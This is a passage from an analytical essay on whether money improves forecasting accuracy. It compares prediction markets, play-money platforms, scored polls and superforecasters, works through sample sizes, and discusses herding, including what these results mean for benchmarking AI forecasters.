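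Comparing two websites doesn't isolate the effect of currency, because the sites also differ in their users, rules and wording. Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010), in *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, avoided much of this problem by analyzing 44,169 trading observations from iPredict, a New Zealand exchange that offered both real-money and play-money contracts. The real-money contracts were significantly more accurate on matched events. When all events were pooled, the play-money contracts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant.

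Both results can be correct. Suppose that on 100 shared questions the real-money price scores 0.15 and the play-money price scores 0.17, where lower is better. Suppose the exchange also lists 100 easy questions for play money only, and traders there score 0.05. The play-money average over all 200 questions is then 0.11, which looks better than 0.15 even though the play-money crowd did worse on the shared questions. Any comparison of platform averages over different questions can mislead in this way.

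The iPredict result on equal events is the best early evidence that real money improves accuracy. It is less precise than 44,169 observations would suggest, because all the trades on one election share one outcome and so are not independent tests.

### Nineteen film openings

Outside sports, play-money forecasts had a lower error than real-money forecasts in Gruca and colleagues' main comparison. They compared forecasts of the first four weeks' box office takings for 19 films released between 1998 and 2007, using play-money prices from the Hollywood Stock Exchange and real-money prices from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange that limits each account to $500.

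On a scale where 0 is a perfect forecast and 2 is the worst possible, the mean error was 0.31 for play money and 0.41 for real money. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067), but the researchers' figures leave little room for a real-money advantage. The 95% range runs from real money being better by about 0.01 to play money being better by about 0.20.

Two films account for two-thirds of the gap in error between the play-money and real-money markets. *Tears of the Sun* earned $41 million in four weeks, and the error was 0.26 for play money and 0.89 for real money. *The Fountain* earned less than $10 million, and the error was 0.58 for play money and 1.18 for real money. Without those two films, the average gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04.

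The Iowa market was also not very representative of real-money markets. Only people with a university connection could trade, and for eight of the films, every trader was a student trading with money from the organizers, typically $5 or $10. Gruca and colleagues warn that people may take more risks with money they have been given. There is little sign in their data that this caused the difference, however, since play money was ahead by 0.11 on those eight films and by 0.09 on the other 11.

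The conversion of Iowa prices into dollar forecasts may have mattered more. Iowa traders bought contracts on ranges of a film's takings, and the researchers fitted a bell curve to the prices to infer a single figure. With *Tears of the Sun*, traders paid about 87 cents for the contract on takings above $60 million. That price shows that traders expected more than $60 million, but not how much more, so the size of the error depends partly on the assumed curve.

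Both markets picked the right range for seven films and the wrong range for another seven. Iowa alone was right about three, and the Hollywood Stock Exchange alone was right about two.

These early studies probably disagree largely because "real money" meant something different in each. TradeSports was an open gambling site where people deposited their own funds, while some Iowa traders had $5 and were trading for a course assignment. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, had an enormous crowd of people who followed films for pleasure. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues say that a market gets people to reveal what they think, gets them to do research, and combines their opinions. Money seems most likely to help with research. That would fit a tie on football, where the research is already public, and a real-money advantage on other subjects, where someone has to do it. The film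 results also fit if enthusiasts do their research for free.

### What larger datasets add

Online platforms have since produced far more data. In 2026, a Tel Aviv University team led by Michael Gilead published an analysis in *PNAS* of 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and 12 subject areas. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the team's main conclusion that the forecasts were highly calibrated overall and that this broad pattern held across platforms.

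NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the probabilities were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate later mainly because forecasters got better at separating events that would happen from events that would not. The researchers also found that forecasters consistently overestimated the chances of events involving armed conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events connected with elections.

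The four platforms can all be well calibrated and still differ in accuracy, because even a perfectly calibrated forecast can carry very little information. They also host different questions, so comparing their Brier scores would not show how real money affects accuracy unless researchers matched the questions first.

Brier.fyi, built by a developer called wasabipesto, does that matching by linking markets on essentially the same question across the same four platforms, then grading them against one another. wasabipesto's *Calibration City* reported results for 931 linked markets. Kalshi led by only a few percent, and no platform was best on every topic. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, while Metaculus did best on science. Manifold, whose co-founder Austin Chen had donated to the project, ranked low.

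These results slightly favour real-money markets, but the sample is smaller than the count of 931 markets suggests. Each matched question needs at least two markets, so there are at most 465 questions, and any particular pair of platforms shares fewer than that. Splitting the results by topic makes each sample smaller still.

For a thesis, an undergraduate planned a more focused test of Polymarket against Manifold and opened a Manifold market on the result, *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?*. The student planned to find at least 150 pairs of markets with identical resolution criteria and compare their prices one week before resolution. If Polymarket were no more accurate, each difference in log score would be equally likely to favor either platform. The student would flip the signs of the differences at random about 10,000 times and check whether Polymarket's real advantage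 exceeded 95% of the simulated ones. The Manifold market had not resolved by September 2025, so the thesis has not yet produced a result.

In an early plot of about 100 market pairs, most Manifold prices stayed fairly close to Polymarket's, but a few didn't change for long periods while Polymarket's moved. One of these markets was about how many SpaceX Starship launches would reach space in 2024. The student explained that these markets got little attention on Manifold and stayed mispriced for a while.

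A few neglected markets can determine the result of the comparison. Suppose the two platforms are equally accurate on 145 questions, but on the other five Manifold's price is stuck at 85% while Polymarket's is 10%, and none of the five events happens. On each of those five, Manifold's squared error is higher by 0.85² − 0.10², or 0.7125. Averaged over all 150 questions, the difference is 0.024. A researcher who excluded markets with few traders, as one commenter recommended, might find no difference.

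*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that Manifold markets that lasted 7 to 20 days and attracted no more than 175 mana in trades were among the least informative, even close to resolution. It recommends relying only on markets that stay open for at least 20 days and attract at least 350 mana in trades. An AI developer who compares a model with Manifold prices therefore has to decide which markets to include, and a looser rule will usually make the human benchmark easier to beat.

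Servan-Schreiber and others compared real-money markets with play-money markets. Decker examined how accuracy changes as more money enters a real-money market. Larger Polymarket markets were not consistently more accurate, but that comparison is unreliable because people put more money into events that interest them, and those events may be harder or easier to forecast.

Decker avoided this problem by using lucky wins. Suppose two traders take opposite sides of an election that the market prices at 50%. One also trades on New York's weather and the other on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. The winner will tend to put some of the winnings into their other interest, so chance decides whether the weather or basketball market receives extra money. Decker found that such windfalls did not change accuracy in the short run, because they did not change prices.

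This weakens the idea that each additional dollar improves accuracy. It does not show how accurate markets would be without any money, because the people who received the windfalls had already chosen to trade for cash. Decker also thinks it possible, even probable, that traders who expect a large market will invest in better forecasting methods, an effect that short-run windfalls would not capture.

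### Hypermind's claim of parity

Servan-Schreiber has made the most sustained case that crowds can forecast well without money, using evidence first from the football season and then from Hypermind. During 2016 and 2017, he compared Hypermind's daily probabilities with those of two real-money markets, PredictIt and Betfair, on four political events: the Brexit vote, Donald Trump's nomination, Trump's election and Emmanuel Macron's election. Hypermind was the most accurate on all four, by an average of 16% over PredictIt and 17% over Betfair.

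Daily tracking produces many data points, but they cover only four outcomes, which Servan-Schreiber chose because they had shocked people. A crowd that gave outsiders slightly better chances than other crowds did would look skilled on such a list, but might look inaccurate in a year when the favorites won.

Hypermind's full record is more informative. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, July 2026) compares Hypermind's 1,141 resolved markets with 259 from Polymarket and 183 from Kalshi. The real-money markets came from Brier.fyi and were chosen because they had close counterparts on other platforms. Hypermind's markets were mostly about elections and geopolitics, so Servan-Schreiber recalculated the Polymarket and Kalshi scores as if those platforms had the same mix of topics.

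| Platform | Brier score on its own mix of topics | Brier score on Hypermind's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Polymarket | 0.165 | 0.155 |
| Kalshi | 0.199 | 0.151 |

Hypermind appears more accurate than both, but Servan-Schreiber claims only that its accuracy is very likely in the same range. He acknowledges that a conclusive test would need prices taken at the same time on identically worded questions. The question sets compared here differ, and adjusting for topic cannot fully correct for that because questions on the same topic vary in difficulty. One political question may ask about a close election and another about a leader who is almost certain to remain in office through the month.

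The adjustment also puts a lot of weight on a few markets. Economic questions made up 21% of Hypermind's list but 7% (about 13 markets) of the Kalshi sample. Kalshi scored 0.073 on those. If it had scored 0.125, as Polymarket did on its own economic questions, its adjusted score would have been about 0.162 instead of 0.151.

Hypermind leads Polymarket by 0.036 and Kalshi by 0.032. Assuming scores on individual markets have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% margins of error for these leads are roughly 0.03 and 0.04, respectively. Chance could easily explain the lead over Kalshi, and the lead over Polymarket is only just outside the margin before allowing for differences between the questions.

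The scores may also measure accuracy at different times. Brier.fyi scores each market at the midpoint of its life. The comparison table labels Hypermind's 0.119 as a midpoint score too, but the accompanying text describes it only as an overall mean, and Hypermind's main results average the scores from every day a market was open. Such an average can differ from a midpoint score because it includes the first days, when people know least, and the last days, when the outcome may be nearly certain.

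Even if all three figures are midpoint scores, the midpoint comes a year before the answer on a two-year question but only a few days before it on a one-week question. Hypermind's questions often run for months or years, which should make them harder to forecast. For this reason, the comparison may understate Hypermind's accuracy.

The treatment of questions with several possible answers could work the other way. Hypermind scored each answer as a separate yes/no forecast. If there are K possible answers and a forecaster gives each one the same chance, the average score is

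(K − 1) ÷ K².

A forecaster who knows nothing about a race and gives every candidate the same probability gets a Brier score, averaged across candidates, of 0.25 when there are two candidates but 0.09 when there are ten. A score of 0.09 would be excellent on ordinary yes/no questions.

This effect explains little of Hypermind's result. On its 694 two-outcome markets alone, Hypermind scored 0.249 on the doubled scale, or about 0.125 on the ordinary one. That is only slightly worse than 0.119 and still better than the adjusted scores for Polymarket and Kalshi. The same effect may also improve those scores, because Brier.fyi splits multiple-choice markets into yes/no questions.

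Servan-Schreiber also found similar calibration on all three platforms. The average gap between price and actual frequency was 1.8 percentage points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. Chance could explain Hypermind's gap but not the other two. This does not show that Hypermind is better calibrated, because a bias that would be obvious in Kalshi's 347,373 markets could go undetected in Hypermind's much smaller sample.

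The report gives more support to Servan-Schreiber's claim that useful forecasts don't require money than to the claim that money adds nothing. One play-money market that forecasts well is enough to establish the first claim, and Hypermind's score of 0.125 on two-outcome markets is half the error of a forecaster who always says 50%. For the second, he would need matched questions on which play money did as well as real money. Defenders of real money can accept the first claim and still believe that a market like Hypermind would improve if its traders had more to gain.

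Hypermind opened fewer than 100 markets a year and averaged about 860 trades on each, while Manifold lists many markets that hardly anyone trades. Hypermind's record therefore does not show that every play-money market is accurate, and an AI that beats a typical Manifold price has not necessarily matched the accuracy of Hypermind's crowd.

### How many matched questions would settle it

Small differences in accuracy between crowds can change whether an AI appears to outperform humans. Suppose that on the same questions a real-money market scores 0.120, a play-money market scores 0.130 and an AI scores 0.125. The AI beats only one of the two crowds. A useful study should therefore be able to detect a gap of about 0.01.

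The number of questions it needs depends on that gap, d, and on s, the standard deviation of the difference between the two markets' scores on each question. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number is about

n = (2.8 × s ÷ d)².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the significance level, and 0.84, which sets the chance of detection. If s is 0.10 and d is 0.01, the comparison needs 28², or 784, matched questions.

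| Standard deviation of the score difference | Questions to detect a gap of 0.02 | Questions to detect a gap of 0.01 | Questions to detect a gap of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (as in the football study) | 31 | 125 | 502 |
| 0.10 | 196 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0.15 | 441 | 1,764 | 7,056 |

The right value of s depends on how far apart the prices usually are. A value of 0.10 seems reasonable for general questions. In *predictive performance on metaculus vs manifold markets*, a gap of 0.023 between Metaculus and Manifold was significant on 64 questions, which would normally require a standard deviation, s, of no more than about 0.09. Neglected markets raise s, which is about 0.13 in the invented example with five stale Manifold prices.

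The football study was large enough by this standard, since it covered 208 games and needed only 125. Its tie is therefore evidence that play-money and real-money markets are about equally accurate, though only for football. The four political events of 2016 and 2017 are far too few. The film study is also far too small to detect small differences, although it uses a different measure of error. Its result does make a large real-money advantage unlikely.

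With 150 pairs, the Polymarket thesis could reliably detect a gap of about 0.02 but not 0.01. Commenters who simulated the test before the data were ready put its chance of finding a modest Polymarket advantage between one in three and better than even, depending on how they modeled the errors.

Brier.fyi's matched sample is also too small to rank platforms that are close together. With s at 0.10, a comparison of two platforms on 465 shared questions could detect only gaps of about 0.013 or more. With the 183 Kalshi markets in Hypermind's comparison, the smallest detectable gap would be about 0.02, even if all of them had matches on the same rival platform. If Kalshi's lead of a few percent means 3% of a score around 0.15, the gap is 0.0045, and confirming it would take nearly 4,000 questions.

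Comparing two crowds requires both to answer the same question at the same time, and more data does not remove this requirement. Hypermind's 1,141 markets outnumber the 784 in the table, but researchers cannot pair them with Polymarket or Kalshi markets. The million forecasts in the Tel Aviv study can establish calibration very precisely, but without matched questions they cannot show which of two crowds is more accurate.

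Related questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a study includes separate markets on the winner of each swing state, one national polling error can make a crowd wrong about all of them. If questions come in groups of five and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, from 784 questions to about 1,725. The student's plan to exclude related political markets addresses this problem but also removes many of the questions that Polymarket and Manifold share.

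## Scored polls and paid panels compared with markets

Trading in a market produces a single probability, but the operator of a scored poll has to choose a formula to combine participants' stated probabilities. Depending on the formula, the same group can look like weak or strong forecasters.

### From many forecasts to one

The simplest formula is the mean. A median, such as the time-weighted one on Metaculus, is less sensitive to a few extreme answers. The Good Judgment Project went further when it competed in a tournament run by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, describe a formula that keeps only the most recent 20% of forecasts on a question. It then weights each remaining forecaster by past accuracy, from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, and raises those weights to the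 fourth power. Finally, it pushes the weighted mean, p, away from 50%:

adjusted probability = p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²).

This is the same formula that Le used to correct market prices, with a slope of 2.

In the invented example below, five people forecast whether a ceasefire will last until the end of the month. Because there are so few people, the example drops forecasts more than a week old instead of keeping only the latest 20%.

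| Forecaster | Forecast | Days since last update | Track-record weight | Weight to the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 80% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| David | 70% | 2 | 0.9 | 0.656 |
| Emma | 60% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Farid | 40% | 20 | 0.8 | Dropped |
| Grace | 30% | 35 | 0.3 | Dropped |

The mean of all five forecasts is 56% and the median is 60%. Dropping Farid and Grace raises the mean to 70%. Weighting by track record raises it to 75%, because Carla and David count for far more than Emma. The last step raises it to 90%. The squared error of this final forecast is 0.01 if the ceasefire lasts and about 0.8 if it collapses, compared with 0.19 and 0.31 for the simple mean.

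The last step makes the average forecast more extreme because each forecaster may have evidence the others lack. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, which is 84%. The mean of the two forecasts is 70%, and the formula, with an exponent of 2, raises it to the same 84%. If both people had read the same article, however, 70% would have been right and the adjustment would overshoot. The best exponent therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The project chose 2 because it had worked on an earlier year's data.

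### Random assignment to polls or markets

The Good Judgment Project also ran the largest experiment on polls and markets, reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). The project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or a scored poll and compared the results on 261 geopolitical events. Servan-Schreiber, who argues that design matters more than money, was a co-author of the paper.

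Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* describes an experiment that compared people who traded in a market, people who forecast alone, and people who forecast in teams of up to 15. It ran for two ten-month seasons. The researchers moved superforecasters into a separate group after each season, so a few known top forecasters cannot explain the result.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters, then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions. In *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* (Scientific American), Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10 to 20%. The winning polls combined teamwork with a statistical formula, so the result does not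 show that simply polling strangers online would beat a market.

Atanasov gives several reasons for the polls' success. A record of about 20 questions was enough to identify better forecasters. Accurate forecasters also tended to update often and in small steps, and the formula could reward this habit before it led to trading profits. People who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate, which is a problem for markets because traders decide how much to bet partly by judging their own knowledge. In later research, Atanasov found that traders often misjudged when to bet heavily.

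The researchers in this experiment used a play-money market and ranked traders by their earnings. In the season that Dana and colleagues studied, anyone who traded on at least 25 events received a $250 gift card, regardless of how well they did. The best traders could also earn a place on the leaderboard or an invitation to join the superforecasters.

Seer's *An article shows a method over performing prediction market* objects that a market without monetary incentives is not a real prediction market, and that the organizers could easily have made the $250 depend on trading results. Seer, a prediction-market project, has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair against anyone who cites the experiment as proof that polls beat Polymarket. Atanasov also says nobody knows whether strong cash incentives and thousands of traders would have helped the market. But the organizers could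 also have paid the poll's forecasters for accuracy, which might have improved the poll.

### Prices and stated beliefs from the same traders

Dana and colleagues compared a market with a poll of its own traders. Each of 535 people in the project's market had to state a probability before placing an order, while looking at the current price and the best offers. This let the researchers compare the market price with the stated beliefs of the same people, who had the same information. They used 113 yes/no questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days, and about 37,000 completed trades. The table converts their doubled Brier scores to the ordinary scale.

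| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.125 |
| Recent beliefs, weighted by track record | 0.109 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the market price and the full formula | 0.105 |

Changing the formula for combining forecasts reduced the error by 0.037, about four times the final gap between the beliefs and the price. Most of the improvement came from dropping old forecasts and weighting people by their records. Pushing the combined forecast away from 50% added little.

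The full formula's lead over the price could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Dana and colleagues call it a 12% reduction in error, but the scores they report imply about 7.5%. If scores varied as much on other questions, a study would need about 430 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a lead of this size. There is stronger evidence that the beliefs added something to the price. Averaging the two was more accurate than using the price alone on 85% of the questions, and the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The price evidently did not reflect all the information the traders had, even after they had traded.

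That information was most useful early on. In the first half of a question's life, the beliefs were more accurate, scoring 0.116 against the price's 0.136. In the second half, the price was slightly ahead, at 0.093 against 0.096. The researchers' regression implies that, when buyers' and sellers' offers nearly met, the beliefs were the better guide until three months before resolution and the price was better after that. The beliefs did relatively better when the gap between offers was wider.

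The beliefs' early advantage over prices came mostly from better separating events that would happen from those that would not. Traders' reluctance to lock up their balances doesn't readily explain that, though it could have made early prices badly calibrated.

Participants could all see the market price before stating their beliefs, so those beliefs were not independent of the market. The study therefore doesn't show how well these people would have forecast without one. The participants were also unusually committed. All had completed roughly two hours of tests to join, and about 70% had postgraduate training.

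### Evidence in favor of markets

Some theory supports markets. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) models traders who can pay to learn more about an event, and finds that a market is always more accurate than a poll. The model's market has many rounds, so traders can learn from one another's trades, whereas everyone in its poll makes a single announcement at the same time. People on Metaculus or in the Good Judgment teams could revise their forecasts and learn from others, so the theorem is weak evidence about polls of that kind.

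Markets also did better in *Predicting replicability* (2021), which pooled four projects where people forecast whether published research findings would hold up when others repeated the studies. If a forecast of 50% or more counts as predicting success, the markets were correct on 75 of 103 findings and the surveys on 68. The market prices were also more extreme than the survey forecasts. Pushing the survey forecasts away from 50% might have reduced their average error, but it couldn't have changed the number correct, because this never moves a forecast across 50%. Weighting people by their track records could have changed that number.

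In football, the choice of method again seems to matter little. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) found that betting markets were only very slightly more accurate than polls across thousands of games.

### Metaculus and Manifold on shared questions

Metaculus and Manifold have different users and methods, but little or no money is at stake on either. In *predictive performance on metaculus vs manifold markets*, Bosse, a Metaculus employee, compared them on 64 yes/no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Over the period when both platforms had a question open, the average squared error was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. Metaculus was more accurate on 48 of the 64 questions.

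Chance is an unlikely explanation, although many of the questions were about the war in Ukraine and therefore related. The bot's operator also picked questions by personal preference from those that already interested Metaculus users. Metaculus had many more forecasters on average, and some Manifold prices became outdated.

A gap of 0.023 is large for two crowds with so little money at stake. It is more than twice the full formula's lead over the market price in Dana's study. Neglected Manifold markets probably explain part of the gap, but the comparison can't separate the effect of differences in attention from the effects of each site's users' skill or of comparing a median with a price.

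### Superforecasters against real-money markets

Superforecasters are a more selective crowd. Penn Today reports that their combined forecasts beat those of the US intelligence community by about 30% in the IARPA tournament. Results like this may also depend on how the forecasts are combined. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally credited superforecasters in one passage, then changed the wording to the Good Judgment Project's "best-performing aggregation method" to be more prudent. It also points out that top forecasters vary. In the CSET-Foretell tournament, one team's relative Brier score was four times better than that of the official team of top forecasters.

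Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, sells its superforecasters' forecasts and has published two recent comparisons with Polymarket. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* examined 25 interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters had an average error of 0.102, compared with 0.126 for Polymarket. They were more accurate on 76% of 1,756 daily forecasts, but those forecasts concern only 25 decisions.

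The other comparison covers 16 US Senate races. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared probabilities from November 2, the day before the election, and reported Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. Good Judgment calculated both scores on the assumption that Mary Peltola would win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. The Associated Press called the race for Peltola on November 17 (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026), so the scores needed no correction.

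Five races account for the whole lead.

| Race | Superforecasters' probability for the winner | Polymarket's probability for the winner | Contribution to the superforecasters' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.006 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.004 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.003 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.002 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.001 |

The superforecasters' lead over Polymarket would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004 if Iowa alone had gone the other way. Democrats won all five races, and the superforecasters had given the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did in each. A panel that leaned slightly towards Democrats everywhere would have looked skilled in a year when Democrats finished with 56 seats. If Democrats had lost all five races, Polymarket would have led by 0.028 on those races alone. Confirming a lead of 0.015 would take about 350 independent questions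 if the score differences had a standard deviation of 0.10.

The same problem affects other scores from the 2026 elections. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) compares final probabilities of a Democratic Senate majority. Two statistical models, Silver Bulletin and Morris's own FiftyPlusOne, gave 82% and 79%, while Polymarket gave 76% and Kalshi 75.5%. On a single outcome, the Brier score ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to the side that won.

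The timing of Good Judgment's comparison counts in the superforecasters' favor, because it tested Polymarket when its prices were probably near their best. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found the markets were no better than statistical election forecasts for most of the campaign but did better as election day approached. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, acknowledges that the markets beat FiftyPlusOne on individual races in the final days, even though FiftyPlusOne sells its forecasts and had reason to play this down.

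Metaculus likewise says that its crowd beat real-money markets and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight in the 2022 midterms. Both organizations benefit from such results, so they have more reason to publish wins than losses.

### People, formulas and stakes

These comparisons differ in what they hold constant.

| Comparison | People | Method | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasov and colleagues | Randomly assigned | Market against polls | Rank on both sides, with no pay for accuracy |
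| Dana and colleagues | The same traders | Price against combined beliefs | The same for both |
| Metaculus and Manifold | Different crowds | Median against market price | Little or no money on either side |
| Superforecasters and Polymarket | Selected panel against open market | Combined forecasts against market price | Professional work against traders' own money |

Only the two Good Judgment Project experiments isolate the effect of the forecasting method, and neither varied the money at stake. In the Polymarket comparisons, the people, the method and the stakes all differ, so the superforecasters' lead could come from selecting better people. Giving those same people money to trade might make them even more accurate.

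The evidence nevertheless suggests that a crowd can forecast reasonably well without cash rewards for accuracy. Dana's traders earned no cash for being right, yet their combined beliefs scored 0.105, less than half the error of always answering 50%. Whether cash would have improved that score is still unknown. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people from one pool to markets and polls, with and without payment for accuracy.

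The formula for combining forecasts can determine whether an AI beats the crowd, even when the people and the stakes stay the same. An AI that scored 0.120 on Dana's questions would have beaten the simple mean of the traders' beliefs but lost to both their market price and the full formula. A developer who reported only the first result could accurately say that the AI had beaten a crowd of 535 people.

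## Herding and the correction of wrong prices

Forecasters' errors partly cancel when their forecasts are combined, but Metaculus notes in its FAQ that this does not work if the whole group is biased in the same way. Herding, or moving one's forecast towards the visible crowd forecast, makes a shared bias more likely because people who copy the crowd's forecast also copy its error.

### How copying weakens a crowd

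Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters.

| Forecasters | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.05 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

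With a correlation of 0.1, 100 forecasters count for about nine independent ones, and another 900 add less than one more. The total cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is 10. A platform with 100 such forecasters would gain more from halving the correlation than from recruiting any number of new users.

Copying is only one reason forecasters' errors are correlated. People who read the same misleading article will make similar errors even if they never see one another's forecasts, so hiding the crowd forecast can't make individual forecasts fully independent.

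Copying also gives extra influence to whoever answers first. In the invented example below, five people forecast in turn. Everyone after the first states the midpoint between their own estimate and the average so far.

| Order | Own estimate | Stated forecast | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 70% | 55% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 70% | 60.6% | 53.6% |
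| 5 | 70% | 61.8% | 55.2% |

If all five had stated their own estimates, the mean would have been 64% and the median 70%. With copying, the mean is 55% and the median 59%. The first person's estimate has 49% of the weight in the final mean instead of 20%. Using the median does little to correct this, because the other four people have moved towards the first forecast.

In an information cascade, the extreme case of herding, everyone after the first few people ignores their own evidence, so the crowd is no more accurate than the estimate that started the cascade. That estimate can still be accurate if the person who made it was unusually well informed.

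### Profit as a cure and a cause

Forecasters can earn a decent score on a scored poll by repeating the crowd forecast. A market gives traders nothing for agreeing with the price but rewards them for correcting it, which encourages them to undo the effects of herding.

But traders who want to make money also have a reason to learn from the price, because other people may know something they don't. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, model this with a learning rate, λ:

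revised belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × own estimate.

If the price is 55%, a trader who estimates 70% and gives the price a weight (λ) of 0.5 revises their belief to 62.5%, so they stop buying once the price reaches that level. A trader with a λ of 1 accepts any price and never corrects it.

Higher stakes could make a misleading trade more persuasive. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a very expensive bet may look like a sign of good information. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which a biased trader has far more money than the others. The price distortion was larger and lasted longer when the other traders herded and learned slowly. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports an experiment outside markets in which incentives that served the individual increased conformity and worsened group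 decisions.

### Experiments that hide or show other people's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the number of murders recorded in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each of six questions five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing about the others' answers. Students could earn up to 1.40 Swiss francs per estimate for being close to the truth, but nothing for agreeing with the group.

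When students could see other people's answers, their own answers converged. The group's error did not fall significantly, but the students became more confident. The true answer also tended to lie further from the middle of the group's range, so close agreement would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of accuracy.

The groups' error fell slightly, so these results do not show that copying made them less accurate. The questions may explain the fall, because most students guessed too low while a few enormous guesses pulled the displayed average upwards. On Switzerland's population density, for example, the average first guess was 2,644 people per square kilometer and the true figure was 184. Students who had guessed too low could therefore become more accurate by moving towards an average that was too high.

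The experiment shows that paying people for accuracy doesn't stop them from copying each other. The students had no incentive to conform, but other people's answers looked like useful evidence. However, the payments were small, and no student could profit by betting against the group.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran an experiment on Estimize, a website where finance professionals, students and others forecast company earnings. Users earn points, public recognition and prizes such as an Apple Watch. At the time, users could see the current average and one another's forecasts before submitting their own. In 2015, Da and Huang hid this information from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen companies. These "blind" users could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang then matched each blind forecast with an ordinary one that another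 user had made within 24 hours.

The blind forecasts were less accurate individually, but their average was closer to the truth for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. A fair coin would land heads at least 62 times in 103 tosses about 2% of the time. By that simple test the evidence is reasonably good, though much weaker than Da and Huang's reported p-value of less than 0.0001 implies.

A crowd can get worse while its members get better because

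crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their mean. Suppose a company earns 100 cents per share and two people independently forecast 94 and 108. Their average is 101, which is off by 1 cent. If they can see an earlier forecast, they might say 103 and 105 instead. Both are now closer to the truth, but their average is 104, which is off by 4 cents.

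| | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent forecasts (94 and 108) | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| After copying (103 and 105) | 17 | 1 | 16 |

In a pilot with 13 companies, Da and Huang also compared each user's blind forecast with their final forecast after seeing other users' forecasts. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 10 companies and less accurate for two, with one tie. But some of the differences were tiny. For Apple, the blind average was off by 7.44 cents per share and the revised average by 7.45. For Ford, the errors were 3.42 and 3.92 cents.

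In November 2015, Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from each user until that user had submitted their own. Its average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's for 56.7% of announcements before the experiment and 64.1% after the change. There was no control group, so something else may have contributed to the increase. For companies with more than 30 forecasts, the share rose from 62.4% to 66.7%, which could be due to chance. Hiding forecasts may therefore matter most for small crowds.

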